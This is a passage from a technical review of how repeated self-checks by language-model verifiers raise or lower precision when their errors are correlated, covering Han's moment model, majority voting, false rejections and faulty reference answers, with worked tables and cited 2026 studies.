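This problem may not fade as models improve. Zhou and colleagues had the same verifiers judge solutions from all 15 generators. As the generators got stronger, the verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones. The share of wrong solutions rejected had no predictable relation to problem difficulty in their data, so the drop more likely comes from the errors themselves than from strong generators failing only on hard problems, where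 checking is hard too.

The pattern also appears when the verifier is a set of tests rather than a language model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a preprint from Microsoft Research India, examined programs that passed a benchmark's basic tests but failed a more thorough set. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this rate was 0.97.

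Iyengar also found that the effect disappears when the passing score is set separately for each generator. Nineteen reward models, which give a solution a score instead of a verdict, scored the MATH-500 answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. With one fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set each generator's passing score so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong, so its errors were no harder to separate from its correct answers.

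Part of the effect in Zhou and colleagues' data may be a shift of this kind, because verifiers that return only "correct" or "incorrect" have no passing score to adjust. When a verifier is run repeatedly, the share of passes that must accept can serve as the passing score.

A stronger model is both a stronger generator and a stronger verifier, but its better verification may not make up for its subtler errors. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 accepted 7 of its 58 wrong solutions to competition problems from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, while the 70-billion-parameter version accepted 35 of its 42. These are small samples from one model family, and the larger model also accepted 27 of its 28 correct solutions, so it may have accepted almost anything. Either way, it accepted more than 80% of its wrong solutions on one pass, and later passes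 would have to catch them.

### How strong are the correlations?

Most published correlations measure something related to repeated self-checks, not the self-checks themselves. Xin, for example, applies the same formula to the errors of a rule-based program that grades a model's solutions. The study used GRPO, a training method in which a model writes a group of solutions to one problem and learns from the ones that score above the group's average. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 24,998 groups of eight solutions, and the program compared each final answer with the reference. The program's errors had a correlation of 0.530 within groups (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560). A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.657, which would make eight verdicts equivalent to 1.43 independent ones, but Xin calls this figure preliminary.

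The correlation comes from particular types of answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.469 for fractions and 0.685 for square roots. Solutions to one problem tend to end in the same kind of expression, so if the program handles that kind badly, it can fail on all the solutions at once.

Xin's eight verdicts are on eight different texts. Rerunning a rule-based program on *one* text returns the same verdict every time, so by the definition above its ρ would be exactly 1. Xin also warns that the figure mixes easy and hard problems, which would produce a correlation even if errors were independent within each problem. The uneven verifier is an example of the same effect with solutions instead of problems. Such a correlation is real for anyone who relies on the verdicts without knowing which cases are hard, but it does not identify a cause. The 0.53 is best read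 as a worked example of the formula, not as an estimate for a language model that checks its own proof five times.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how strongly errors correlate between different language models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers on 1,000 items were compared with the majority label from 100 people per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, with a range of 0.161 to 0.603 across pairs. The nine judges were thus worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

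All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy was right roughly 94% of the time.

Kohli checked whether hard items explain the shortfall, measuring difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. Sorting items into three levels of difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall, and ten levels accounted for 13.5%. That leaves most of it to other causes, although the items people disagree on are not necessarily the ones that are hard for models. Some shared "errors" on the contested items may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

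In a much larger study, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after a regression controlled for company and architecture, which fits the finding that better generators make errors that are harder to catch.

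Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models agree on a wrong answer, since question writers design some wrong options to be tempting. But a verifier that shares a model's wrong answer will miss the error whether the cause is their training data or a tempting option.

Two runs of one model probably err together even more often than these figures show for different models, since the runs share weights, training data and usually the prompt. This is not guaranteed, because when a verifier is uncertain, its verdicts can vary from run to run, and this noise lowers the correlation between its passes without making any one of them better. Kohli's main runs used a temperature of 0, which keeps this noise to a minimum.

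Iyengar comes closer to the case of interest, using a public dataset of 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers by Llama 3.1 70B, each with verdicts from eight language-model judges. The judges accepted a wrong answer about half the time on average, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. If the judges had erred independently at that average rate, six or more would have accepted at most about 15% of the answers. Iyengar treats the share of judges that accept an answer as the answer's acceptance rate and models a repeated check as a call to a randomly chosen judge. This is the right mathematical structure for q, but the data contain only one verdict per judge on each answer, rather than repeated verdicts from the same judge.

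### Grading errors that look like shared errors

All of these measurements depend on correct reference answers, and a case from June 2026 shows what can happen when the references are bad. Chen reported on 67 models from 21 providers that had answered the same 330 MATH-500 questions. All 67 were marked wrong on the same 17 questions (5.2%). This was about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations, and Chen interpreted the excess as a sign of a shared failure that pairwise correlations miss.

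In September Chen published a correction, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had traced all 17 questions on which every model had been marked wrong to evaluation errors: 16 grading defects and one truncated answer. Some reference answers, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", were in a form that the grader could not match to any response. The corrected count was 0 of 330, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A similar result on graduate-level science questions fell from 10 of 79 to 0 of 54 after Chen removed questions that made no sense without their multiple-choice options.

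A faulty reference answer can cause every model to be marked wrong on the same question, which looks the same as a shared blind spot. Testing more models makes the apparent blind spot more convincing, and a correlation coefficient can't distinguish the two causes, so someone has to read the questions. Repeated verification has the same problem, because a correct solution with a wrong label looks like an error that a good verifier accepts on every pass.

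The audit doesn't affect Chen's proof about pairwise correlations, since the proof uses no data. It also doesn't show that single models lack blind spots. If at least one of 67 models can solve each problem, picking the right model for each problem would work very well, but a model that checks its own work can't draw on the other models' answers.

### Repeated verdicts on a model's own errors

Measuring the spread of q over a model's own wrong solutions would answer the question directly. A search found no study that does this by running one verifier many times on each of a large set of its own errors and reporting how strongly the verdicts correlate.

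*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which averages the scores from repeated runs of one verifier, allows an indirect estimate of how much error the runs share. Accuracy rose from 74.7% with one run to 77.5% with 16, which removed only about a ninth of the errors. If runs erred independently at the single-run rate, even a simple majority vote of 15 would be right about 98% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the method averages scores instead of counting votes and the verifier was not necessarily judging its own work. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain without a great deal of shared error. The paper attributes the diminishing gains to correlated biases on harder examples, and notes that averaging reduces a score's variance but not its bias.

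Huang and Yang, by contrast, write that their verifier seldom misses critical errors in olympiad problems, so they expect few serious errors to have a q near 1. Their verifier may be that good, since a strict prompt and a strong model could both lower q for all errors. The two views needn't conflict, because they concern different models and tasks.

Measuring ρ directly would not be difficult. It would require several hundred wrong solutions from one model, human-checked labels, and a few dozen verification runs by the same model on each solution. Xin's statistic would then give ρ if it were applied to the repeated verdicts on each solution instead of the eight solutions to each problem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* already takes 64 verdicts per solution, so this many runs is feasible.

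Five runs per solution could produce a reasonable estimate of ρ, given enough solutions, but would reveal little about the size of the blind spot. An error with a q of 0.95 usually survives five passes but rarely survives 64, so with only a few runs it tends to look the same as an error that the verifier can never see.

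## How much does each further check add when errors are shared?

If a verifier is more likely to accept some wrong solutions than others, α^k understates the share of wrong solutions that it accepts on all k passes. Han derived the correct share in July 2026.

Han gives each of the generator's wrong solutions its own acceptance rate q, drawn from a distribution G. All k passes accept a solution with rate q with probability q^k. The share of wrong solutions that survive k passes is therefore the average of q^k over G, which statisticians call the k-th *moment* of G and write as

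m_k = E[q^k].

The first moment, m₁, is α. If every wrong solution has the same q, m_k equals α^k. If q varies between solutions, m_k exceeds α^k from the second pass on, because solutions with a high q contribute most to the average of q^k. For the uneven verifier described earlier, m₅ is about 0.39, while α⁵ = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

Precision follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose for now that the verifier never rejects a correct solution, and that the generator is right with probability p. Then a share p of all solutions is correct and survives, while a share (1 − p)·m_k is wrong and survives, so

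precision after k passes = p / (p + (1 − p)·m_k).

### Why later passes catch fewer errors

Han's main example starts with a pool in which half of the solutions are correct. The verifier accepts 30% of wrong solutions on a single pass, and ρ is 0.3. The acceptance rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b) and its ρ is 1/(a + b + 1), so here a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. Most wrong solutions then have a low q, with about 23% above 0.5 and only about 1.5% above 0.9.

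The table follows 1,000 solutions, of which 500 are wrong. The counts are calculated from Han's formula.

| Pass | Share of remaining wrong solutions accepted | Wrong solutions left | Precision | Wrong solutions left if passes were independent | Precision if passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 150 | 76.9% | 150 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 77 | 86.7% | 45 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 48 | 91.3% | 14 | 97.4% |
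| 4 | 0.69 | 33 | 93.8% | 4 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 25 | 95.3% | 1.2 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 9 | 98.2% | 0.003 | 99.9994% |

The first pass removes 70% of the wrong solutions, and the fifth removes only 26% of those that are left. The verifier's acceptance rate for each solution is the same on every pass, but the mix of wrong solutions changes. The first pass removes most of the errors that the verifier easily catches, so the second pass starts mainly with errors that it tends to accept, and the third starts with an even higher share of them.

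This happens with any distribution of q, unless all the rates are equal. A wrong solution with rate q survives j passes with probability q^j, so each pass increases the share of high-q solutions in the pool. The average acceptance rate among the survivors therefore rises with each pass and approaches the highest rate in G. For a Beta distribution, this average after j passes is (a + j)/(a + b + j), which gives the second column of the table.

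Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 1 divided by this rate. The first five multipliers are 3.3, 2.0, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3, so five passes multiply the odds by about 20. The Odds Law uses 3.3 for every pass, which gives about 410. Han notes that the law is exactly right about the first pass, but correlation makes it too optimistic about every later one.

### From exponential to polynomial decay

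If the checks' errors are independent, each pass divides the number of surviving errors by the same factor, so the number decays exponentially. In Han's example, the factor shrinks towards 1 and the errors disappear much more slowly.

How slowly the failure rate falls depends on the wrong solutions with q close to 1. If q = 1 − s, where s is small, a solution survives k passes with probability about e^(−ks), so the survivors are mostly those with s no larger than about 1/k. If G is a Beta(a, b) distribution, the share of wrong solutions in that range is proportional to k^(−b) when k is large. The failure rate therefore falls as a power of the number of passes (polynomial decay).

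With b = 1.63, doubling a large number of passes cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3.1. Each tenfold improvement requires about four times as many passes:

| Target precision | Passes needed in Han's example | Passes needed under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 65 | 6 |
| 99.99% | about 270 | 8 |

Han acknowledges that other researchers had already found the switch from exponential to polynomial decay in knockout tournaments between answers and in picking the best of many answers with a flawed scoring model. Han adds a specific cause, which is that the errors that survive a verifier's checks are the ones that are hard for it to catch.

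Beyond two passes, the exact figures depend on the choice of a Beta distribution. The mean and ρ determine m₂, so any distribution with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3 gives a precision of 86.7% after two passes. After five passes, precision can be anywhere from 89.7% to 98.0%. It is lowest if the verifier always accepts about 11% of wrong solutions and accepts the rest with probability 0.21 each time. It is highest if the verifier never accepts 41% of wrong solutions and accepts the rest with probability 0.51 each time. Han's 95.3% is within this range, but the 99.8% predicted by independence is above it and so is wrong for every verifier with this mean and correlation.

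### Blind spots and the precision ceiling

In the Beta example precision still approaches 100% eventually, because no wrong solution has a q of exactly 1. Han then adds a blind spot, a group of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts on every pass. If this group makes up a share w of all wrong solutions, m_k can never fall below w, however many passes there are. The highest possible precision is therefore

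p / (p + (1 − p)·w).

If the blind spot covers 10% of wrong solutions and half of the pool is correct at the start, precision can rise to at most 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. How often the verifier catches the other 90% of errors affects how fast precision approaches this limit, but not the limit itself.

With a blind spot of w = 0.1, repeated acceptances can multiply the odds that a solution is correct by at most 10, however many passes are run. If 90% of the generator's solutions are correct before checking, precision can reach at most 98.9%, compared with 52.6% if only 10% are correct, as on very hard problems. In the second case, nearly half of the solutions that survive even a thousand passes are wrong.

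A high ρ does not by itself imply a low ceiling on precision. The uneven and stubborn verifiers have the same α and ρ, but starting from a pool in which half the answers are correct, precision after 64 passes is 98% with the uneven verifier and only 71% with the stubborn one. Errors that a verifier accepts almost every time impose no ceiling in theory, but they limit precision much as a ceiling would when there are few passes.

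### When the verifier also rejects correct solutions

Real verifiers reject some correct solutions, and they may reject some kinds more often than others. Han's second model therefore gives each correct solution its own acceptance rate too, drawn from a distribution H. If h_k is the k-th moment of H, the share of correct solutions that survive k passes is h_k, and Bayes' rule gives

precision after k passes = p·h_k / (p·h_k + (1 − p)·m_k).

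Each pass now removes both correct and wrong solutions, and those left in each group are increasingly the ones the verifier tends to accept. The next pass raises precision only if the verifier accepts the remaining correct solutions more often than the remaining wrong ones.

Han's example uses the same wrong solutions as before and gives the correct ones a Beta(8, 4) distribution, so a single pass accepts two thirds of them. The table starts from 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions. The precision figures are Han's, and the counts are calculated from the two distributions.

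| Passes | Correct solutions left | Wrong solutions left | Precision | Precision if passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 165 | 48 | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 43 | 13 | 77.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 15 | 11 | 5 | 69.1% | 99.9994% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% | nearly 100% |

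Precision peaks at five passes. On the fifth pass, the verifier accepts 75.0% of the remaining correct solutions and 74.2% of the remaining wrong ones, so precision still rises slightly. On the sixth, it accepts 76.5% of the correct ones and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so precision falls. After 20 passes, precision is lower than after one, and only about 1% of the correct solutions are left.

A long series of passes selects whatever the verifier accepts most reliably. In this example the most reliably accepted solutions are wrong, because the distribution for wrong solutions has more weight close to a rate of 1. Han shows that the long-run outcome depends on this comparison. For Beta distributions, it comes down to the second parameter, b, where a smaller b means that more solutions have a rate near 1:

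- If b is larger for wrong solutions than for correct ones, precision approaches 100%.
- If b is the same for both, precision levels off below 100%.
- If b is smaller for wrong solutions, precision eventually falls towards zero.

The example belongs to the third case because b is 1.63 for wrong solutions and 4 for correct ones. Its single-pass β/α is 2.2. Under the Odds Law, that would guarantee that more passes always help, but when acceptance rates vary, a ratio above 1 guarantees only that the first pass helps.

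Even a low rate of false rejection can make precision peak and then fall. Suppose the verifier rejects each correct solution with 5% probability on every pass, while the wrong solutions behave as in Han's example. Precision then rises until the 31st pass, when it reaches about 98.5% and about a fifth of the correct solutions remain. By the hundredth pass it has dropped to about 92%. Five passes would be too few to reveal this decline, but 64 might be enough.

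Real verifiers may not behave like the example in the table. It assumes that hardly any correct solutions pass almost every time, which seems unlikely for short solutions that are easy to check. The 70-billion-parameter Llama in the earlier precision table accepted all 385 of its correct solutions on one pass. If a verifier always accepts some correct solutions and some wrong ones, precision settles at a level set by the sizes of the two groups. For instance, if half the solutions in a pool are correct and the verifier always accepts 60% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, precision settles at 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

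Iyengar's results from eight language-model judges also suggest that more checks would usually help. Iyengar fitted Beta distributions to the number of judges that accepted each answer and reported the sum a + b, which is larger when acceptance rates vary less between answers. On MATH-500, this sum was typically about 14 for wrong answers and 2.5 for correct ones. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, so b is about 7 for those, but it can't exceed 2.5 for correct answers. The sums differ in the same direction on graduate-level science questions, at 60 to 270 for wrong answers and about 4 for correct ones.

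However, these fits probably understate how much acceptance varies among wrong answers. A fit with a sum of 14 predicts that six or more of the eight judges would accept about 20% of the wrong answers, but they accepted a third. The fits may describe only how answers to the same problem differ. If so, they leave out problems where nearly every wrong answer looks convincing, and many of the errors with a q close to 1 could come from those problems.

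### Does trying again restore precision?

Han says that false rejections reduce throughput, not precision, which applies to systems that keep generating solutions until one passes. Han adds that trying again "restores the one-sided picture for precision", meaning the simpler model in which the verifier never rejects a correct solution. This claim contradicts Han's own formula for the solutions that pass verification.

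Each attempt has three possible outcomes: the solution is correct and passes all k checks, with probability p·h_k; it is wrong and passes them all, with probability (1 − p)·m_k; or the verifier rejects it. After a rejection, the generator makes a fresh attempt with the same three probabilities. The odds that the accepted solution is correct are therefore p·h_k to (1 − p)·m_k, regardless of how many attempts were needed. This is the same as the two-sided formula, so the result still depends on h_k.

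*Odds Law* gives the same result for a single pass. Aksu defines a verification gate as a loop that draws new solutions until one passes. The formula for the accepted answer's reliability still contains β.

In Han's two-sided example, regenerating after every rejection gives a precision of 78.7% with five passes, compared with 95.3% in the one-sided model. A false rejection lowers precision because it discards a correct answer and triggers another attempt, which may produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. With 20 passes, the loop needs about 119 attempts on average to return a solution, and 38% of the solutions it returns are wrong.

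Han's remark is right in a narrower sense. For solutions drawn with the same p, regenerating gives the same precision as filtering without a second try. Regenerating increases the chance of getting an answer at all, but it requires more model calls.

The loop can even lower precision when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the other half, and the verifier accepts all correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator makes one attempt per problem, 91% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it retries each problem until a solution passes, only 76% are. Precision falls because a single attempt at a hard problem usually produces no accepted solution, while the loop always produces one, and on hard problems that solution is wrong nearly half of the time.

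These calculations assume that the generator does not learn from rejection. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) considers generators that do. False acceptances can then accumulate even if the verifier is reliable on isolated solutions, so the paper proposes a stopping procedure that keeps the expected share of accepted solutions that are wrong below a chosen limit.

### How far Han's model has been tested

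So far Han has tested the model only on simulated verdicts. In one experiment, a program generated verdicts on 4,000 wrong solutions with a ρ of 0.3. Han fitted the model to eight verdicts per solution and used it to predict the precision after more passes. For five passes, the predicted precision was 95.4% and the true precision was 95.3%, while extrapolating from the first pass and assuming independence gave 99.8%. But the program drew its acceptance rates from the same family of distributions that Han then fitted, so the result confirms that the fitting method works when the model is true. It does not show whether any language model behaves this way. Han says that measurements on real pairs of generators and verifiers are in progress.

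The note's introduction makes the empirical evidence look stronger than it is. Han cites Tsui for the claim that an average of 64.5% of self-generated errors survive self-checking, but Tsui's figure is a difference between two conditions, not a survival rate. Han also describes the finding that self-correction can lower accuracy as the characteristic sign of a harmful filter. But the model may change its answer during self-correction, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that filtering unchanged solutions would do harm.

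The model also describes each solution by a single acceptance rate. This is accurate when every pass uses the same verifier and prompt, but not when the passes differ. Suppose the verifier accepts a solution based on a certain misreading of the problem with probability 0.9 under one prompt and 0.1 under another. The average rate is 0.5, so Han's model would predict that both passes accept the solution with probability 0.25, but the true probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Han acknowledges that checks from different families of models would need a separate rate for each family.

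### What changes under a majority vote

With many passes, the all-accept rule keeps only solutions that the verifier accepts nearly every time, but a majority vote almost certainly accepts any solution with an acceptance rate above 0.5 and rejects any below it, whether or not the solution is correct. For example, a wrong solution with an acceptance rate of 0.6 has a probability of about 0.93 of winning a majority of 51 passes.

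Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the general mathematics for questions with two possible answers. Let s be the probability that one verdict on an item is right. For a correct solution this is its acceptance rate, and for a wrong one it is 1 minus that rate. Two more votes can change the outcome only if the previous vote was decided by a single vote. When they do change it, they favor the side that was already more likely. Going from 2n + 1 to 2n + 3 votes changes the probability of a right decision by

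C(2n + 1, n + 1) · [s(1 − s)]^(n+1) · (2s − 1),

where C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 of the 2n + 1 votes. The last factor is positive if s is above one half and negative if it is below. More votes therefore always help on some items and always hurt on others. As the number of votes grows, overall accuracy approaches the share of items with s above one half, plus half of the share with s exactly at one half.

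Political theorists found the same limit in work on juries and elections. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that voters share evidence and background theories even if they never talk to each other. In their example, a government asks its economists whether a recession is coming. If the available data misleadingly suggest healthy growth, most reasonable economists will be wrong. When each economist is more likely right than wrong on 80% of problems and more likely wrong than right on the other 20%, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 80%, not 100%, as the panel grows.

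Their theorem generalizes one that Krishna Ladha proved in 1993 for jurors who are statistically interchangeable, a description that fits repeated runs of one verifier well. Ladha showed that a majority is still more likely to be right than a single juror under certain conditions, for example when the jurors' probability of being right follows a Beta distribution with a mean above one half. Both groups in Han's two-sided example meet this condition, since a single verdict is right 67% of the time on correct solutions and 70% on wrong ones. The table compares the two rules, using figures calculated from Han's distributions and a pool in which half the solutions are correct.

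| Rule | Precision if correct solutions always pass | Precision in the two-sided example | Yield in the two-sided example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 76.9% | 69.0% | 67% |
| At least 3 of 5 accept | 79.6% | 74.8% | 76% |
| All 5 accept | 95.3% | 78.7% | 18% |
| All 20 accept | 99.4% | 62.3% | 1% |
| Majority of a very large number | 81.5% | 79.6% | 89% |

All-accept's advantage over a majority vote depends on the reason given earlier, that false alarms are rare. If the verifier never rejects correct solutions, all-accept is far better, because a majority vote can never remove the 23% of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts more than half the time. If the verifier rejects a third of correct solutions on each pass, a majority vote over very many passes beats all-accept at its best, with slightly higher precision and about five times the yield.

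A panel of different models has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for equally accurate models whose errors depend partly on a shared hidden factor. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (a different quantity from the verdict correlation ρ), the majority vote of an unlimited panel is still wrong about 12% of the time. As the correlation between hidden scores approaches 1, the panel's error rate approaches the 20% of a single model.

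### When more votes stop helping

Accuracy under majority voting can rise at first and then fall. In one of Liu's constructed examples, a single verdict is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the items and with probability 0.4 on the other 30%. Accuracy is 75.0% with one vote, 78.6% with three and 78.9% with five, then drops to 78.5% with seven and continues down towards 70%. The first few votes are enough to get almost all the easy items right. Further votes mostly affect the harder items, where the probability that the majority is wrong gradually approaches certainty. With a different mixture, accuracy falls until five votes and then rises above its starting point, so the trend over the first few votes does not reliably predict the later trend.

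Liu cites two cases from other researchers' experiments. In one, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as researchers added votes. In the other, GPT-4-Turbo chose between two answers as a judge, and its accuracy declined slightly with more votes.

In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu measured how much repeated verdicts by one model improve accuracy. Three open models with at most 8 billion parameters judged whether two questions were duplicates and whether a sentence answered a question. The models weren't checking solutions, and they hadn't written the material they judged. But the design resembles repeated verification in that the same model gave several separate verdicts on each item, which Liu compared with known labels.

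Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate of the three models on a single call and gained almost nothing from repetition. Across three temperatures, a vote of five improved its accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points on one task and 0.04 on the other. At a temperature of 0.2, two of its verdicts on the same item differed for only about 0.6% of the sentence-answering items. Going from one vote to three can change accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, so voting could have little effect here.

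Voting helped more when model outputs were noisier. Raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on the duplicate-question task increased the five-vote gain from −0.06 to 2.57 points. It also lowered the accuracy of a single call, so part of the larger gain only recovered accuracy lost to the added noise. In two further settings at a temperature of 2, chosen in advance and tested on 1,024 new items each, a vote of three improved accuracy by 3.22 and 4.65 points.

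Liu found that, on the sentence-answering task, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2.0 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at 0.2 on a single call, but 1.04 points more accurate in a vote of five. Llama's verdicts varied less from run to run, so a larger share of its errors recurred in every vote.

Liu also proves that a vote of three is guaranteed to beat a single verdict if verdicts disagree often enough. When a single verdict is right more than half of the time, the guarantee holds if two verdicts split, with one right and one wrong, more than twice as often as both are wrong. For a model with 80% accuracy, this requires the correlation between the two verdicts' correctness to be below 0.375. Above that level, a vote of three may still help, depending on how the errors are spread across the items.

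## When does more checking discard correct solutions, and what do wrong reference answers do?

Under the all-accept rule, another pass can remove solutions but can't restore them. A verifier that rejects 5% of correct solutions on each pass removes nearly as many on the fifth pass as on the first, because most of them are still in the pool. It removes far fewer wrong solutions by the fifth pass, because the errors it catches easily are already gone. Correct solutions therefore make up a growing share of what it discards.

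Precision can keep rising even as passes discard more correct solutions than wrong ones. Suppose 500 correct and 20 wrong solutions remain, and the next pass rejects 5% of the correct ones and 25% of the wrong ones. It discards 25 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones, and precision rises from 96.2% to 96.9%. This is a milder problem than in Han's two-sided example, where a long series of passes eventually lowers precision as well.

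### Scattered and clustered losses

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in terms of errors. In their system, a language model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, and a final call combines the reports into a verdict. This procedure runs k times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

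Each extra run can only add flags, so the share of real errors that the system flags (recall) tends to rise with k, while the share of flags that point to real errors tends to fall. Barkallah and colleagues call this second share precision. It describes the rejected material, and it can move in the opposite direction from the share of accepted solutions that are correct. In the example above, only 5 of the 30 rejections were justified, but the share of accepted solutions that were correct still rose.

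They measured the trade-off on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 proofs that frontier models wrote for olympiad and Putnam problems, with a human judgment on every step. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and an ordinary check of the whole proof each found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false flags per proof. The number of false flags at a given recall therefore depends on how the model checks. The advantage was less clear for verdicts on whole proofs, where a single false flag is enough to reject the proof. The modular method caught many more of the flawed proofs, but its rejections were not consistently more accurate.

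False rejections can also be concentrated in particular tasks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that check solutions to a task, such as fixing a bug in a software library or exchanging a customer's order. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks. Across 19 models, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. In the detailed records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected *every* solution to their task.

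One such program checked solutions to a banking task. The agent had written a list of allowed tools but left out a harmless lookup that the task permitted, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent's trial solution did not use the lookup, so the trial could not have exposed the mistake.

These verifiers are programs that an agent writes once, so the result does not measure repeated passes by a language model. It still means the total number of false rejections is not enough to judge a filter. Scattered rejections thin out a data set fairly evenly, and the generator can replace what they remove. But a program that rejects everything removes a whole task on the first pass, and new solutions to that task fail too. In a separate batch of 222 programs by GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 rejected everything under each of four settings. A pipeline that relied on them would have lost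 about a third of its tasks.

Losses also add up when a filter combines different kinds of check. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems. The strictest filter kept a solution only if its final answer was right and it passed three automatic checks, which recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and applied simple rules such as "no negative counts".

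The arithmetic check passed 84.1% of the solutions with the right answer, the consistency check 87.2% and the rules 91.8%. About 66% passed all three, so together the checks discarded about 34% of these solutions. If the checks had all rejected the same solutions, 84% would have passed, and if they had rejected solutions independently, 67% would have. The rejections therefore overlapped no more than chance would predict.

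Whether that is over-pruning depends on what was wrong with the discarded solutions. Zhang regards them as lucky guesses, and accuracy reached 91.0% after five rounds of training with the strict filter, compared with 85.8% when only the final answer counted. A manual audit of 100 rejected solutions led to estimated false-rejection rates of 1.8% to 3.5%, but these are hard to interpret because their denominator is unclear and they don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 100. The consistency check is also crude. It matches variable names as strings and flags a value that changes by more than half across a gap of more than two steps, so it could reject a valid solution that uses "total" for two different things. The strict filter probably did more good than harm for this model and these problems, but the 34% is not a reliable measure of how many solutions were flawed.

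### Why repetition cannot average out a wrong reference

Many filters give the verifier a reference answer, which can be wrong. If the stored answer to the cookie problem were 3 instead of 6, a program that compares final answers would reject every correct solution on every pass and accept a wrong solution that ended in 3. A language model given the reference might sometimes follow its own calculation instead, so its verdicts could vary. But the same wrong reference would bias every pass toward rejecting correct solutions.

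The following example uses invented numbers to separate this loss from ordinary false rejection. Suppose a pool holds 700 correct and 300 wrong solutions. Of the correct solutions, 70 have wrong reference answers, and the verifier accepts each of those 70 solutions with probability 0.3 on each pass. It accepts each of the other 630 with probability 0.95. The acceptance rates of the wrong solutions follow the Beta(0.7, 1.63) distribution from Han's example, so a single pass accepts 30% of them.

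| Pass | Correct solutions removed | Removed correct solutions that faced a wrong reference | Wrong solutions removed | Correct solutions left | Wrong solutions left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 49 | 210 | 620 | 90 | 87% |
| 2 | 45 | 15 | 44 | 575 | 46 | 93% |
| 3 | 33 | 4 | 17 | 542 | 29 | 95% |
| 4 | 28 | 1 | 9 | 514 | 20 | 96% |
| 5 | 26 | fewer than 1 | 5 | 488 | 15 | 97% |

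On the first pass, 28% of the removed solutions are correct. About half are correct on the second pass, and five out of six on the fifth. Precision rises throughout, from 70% before any check to 97%.

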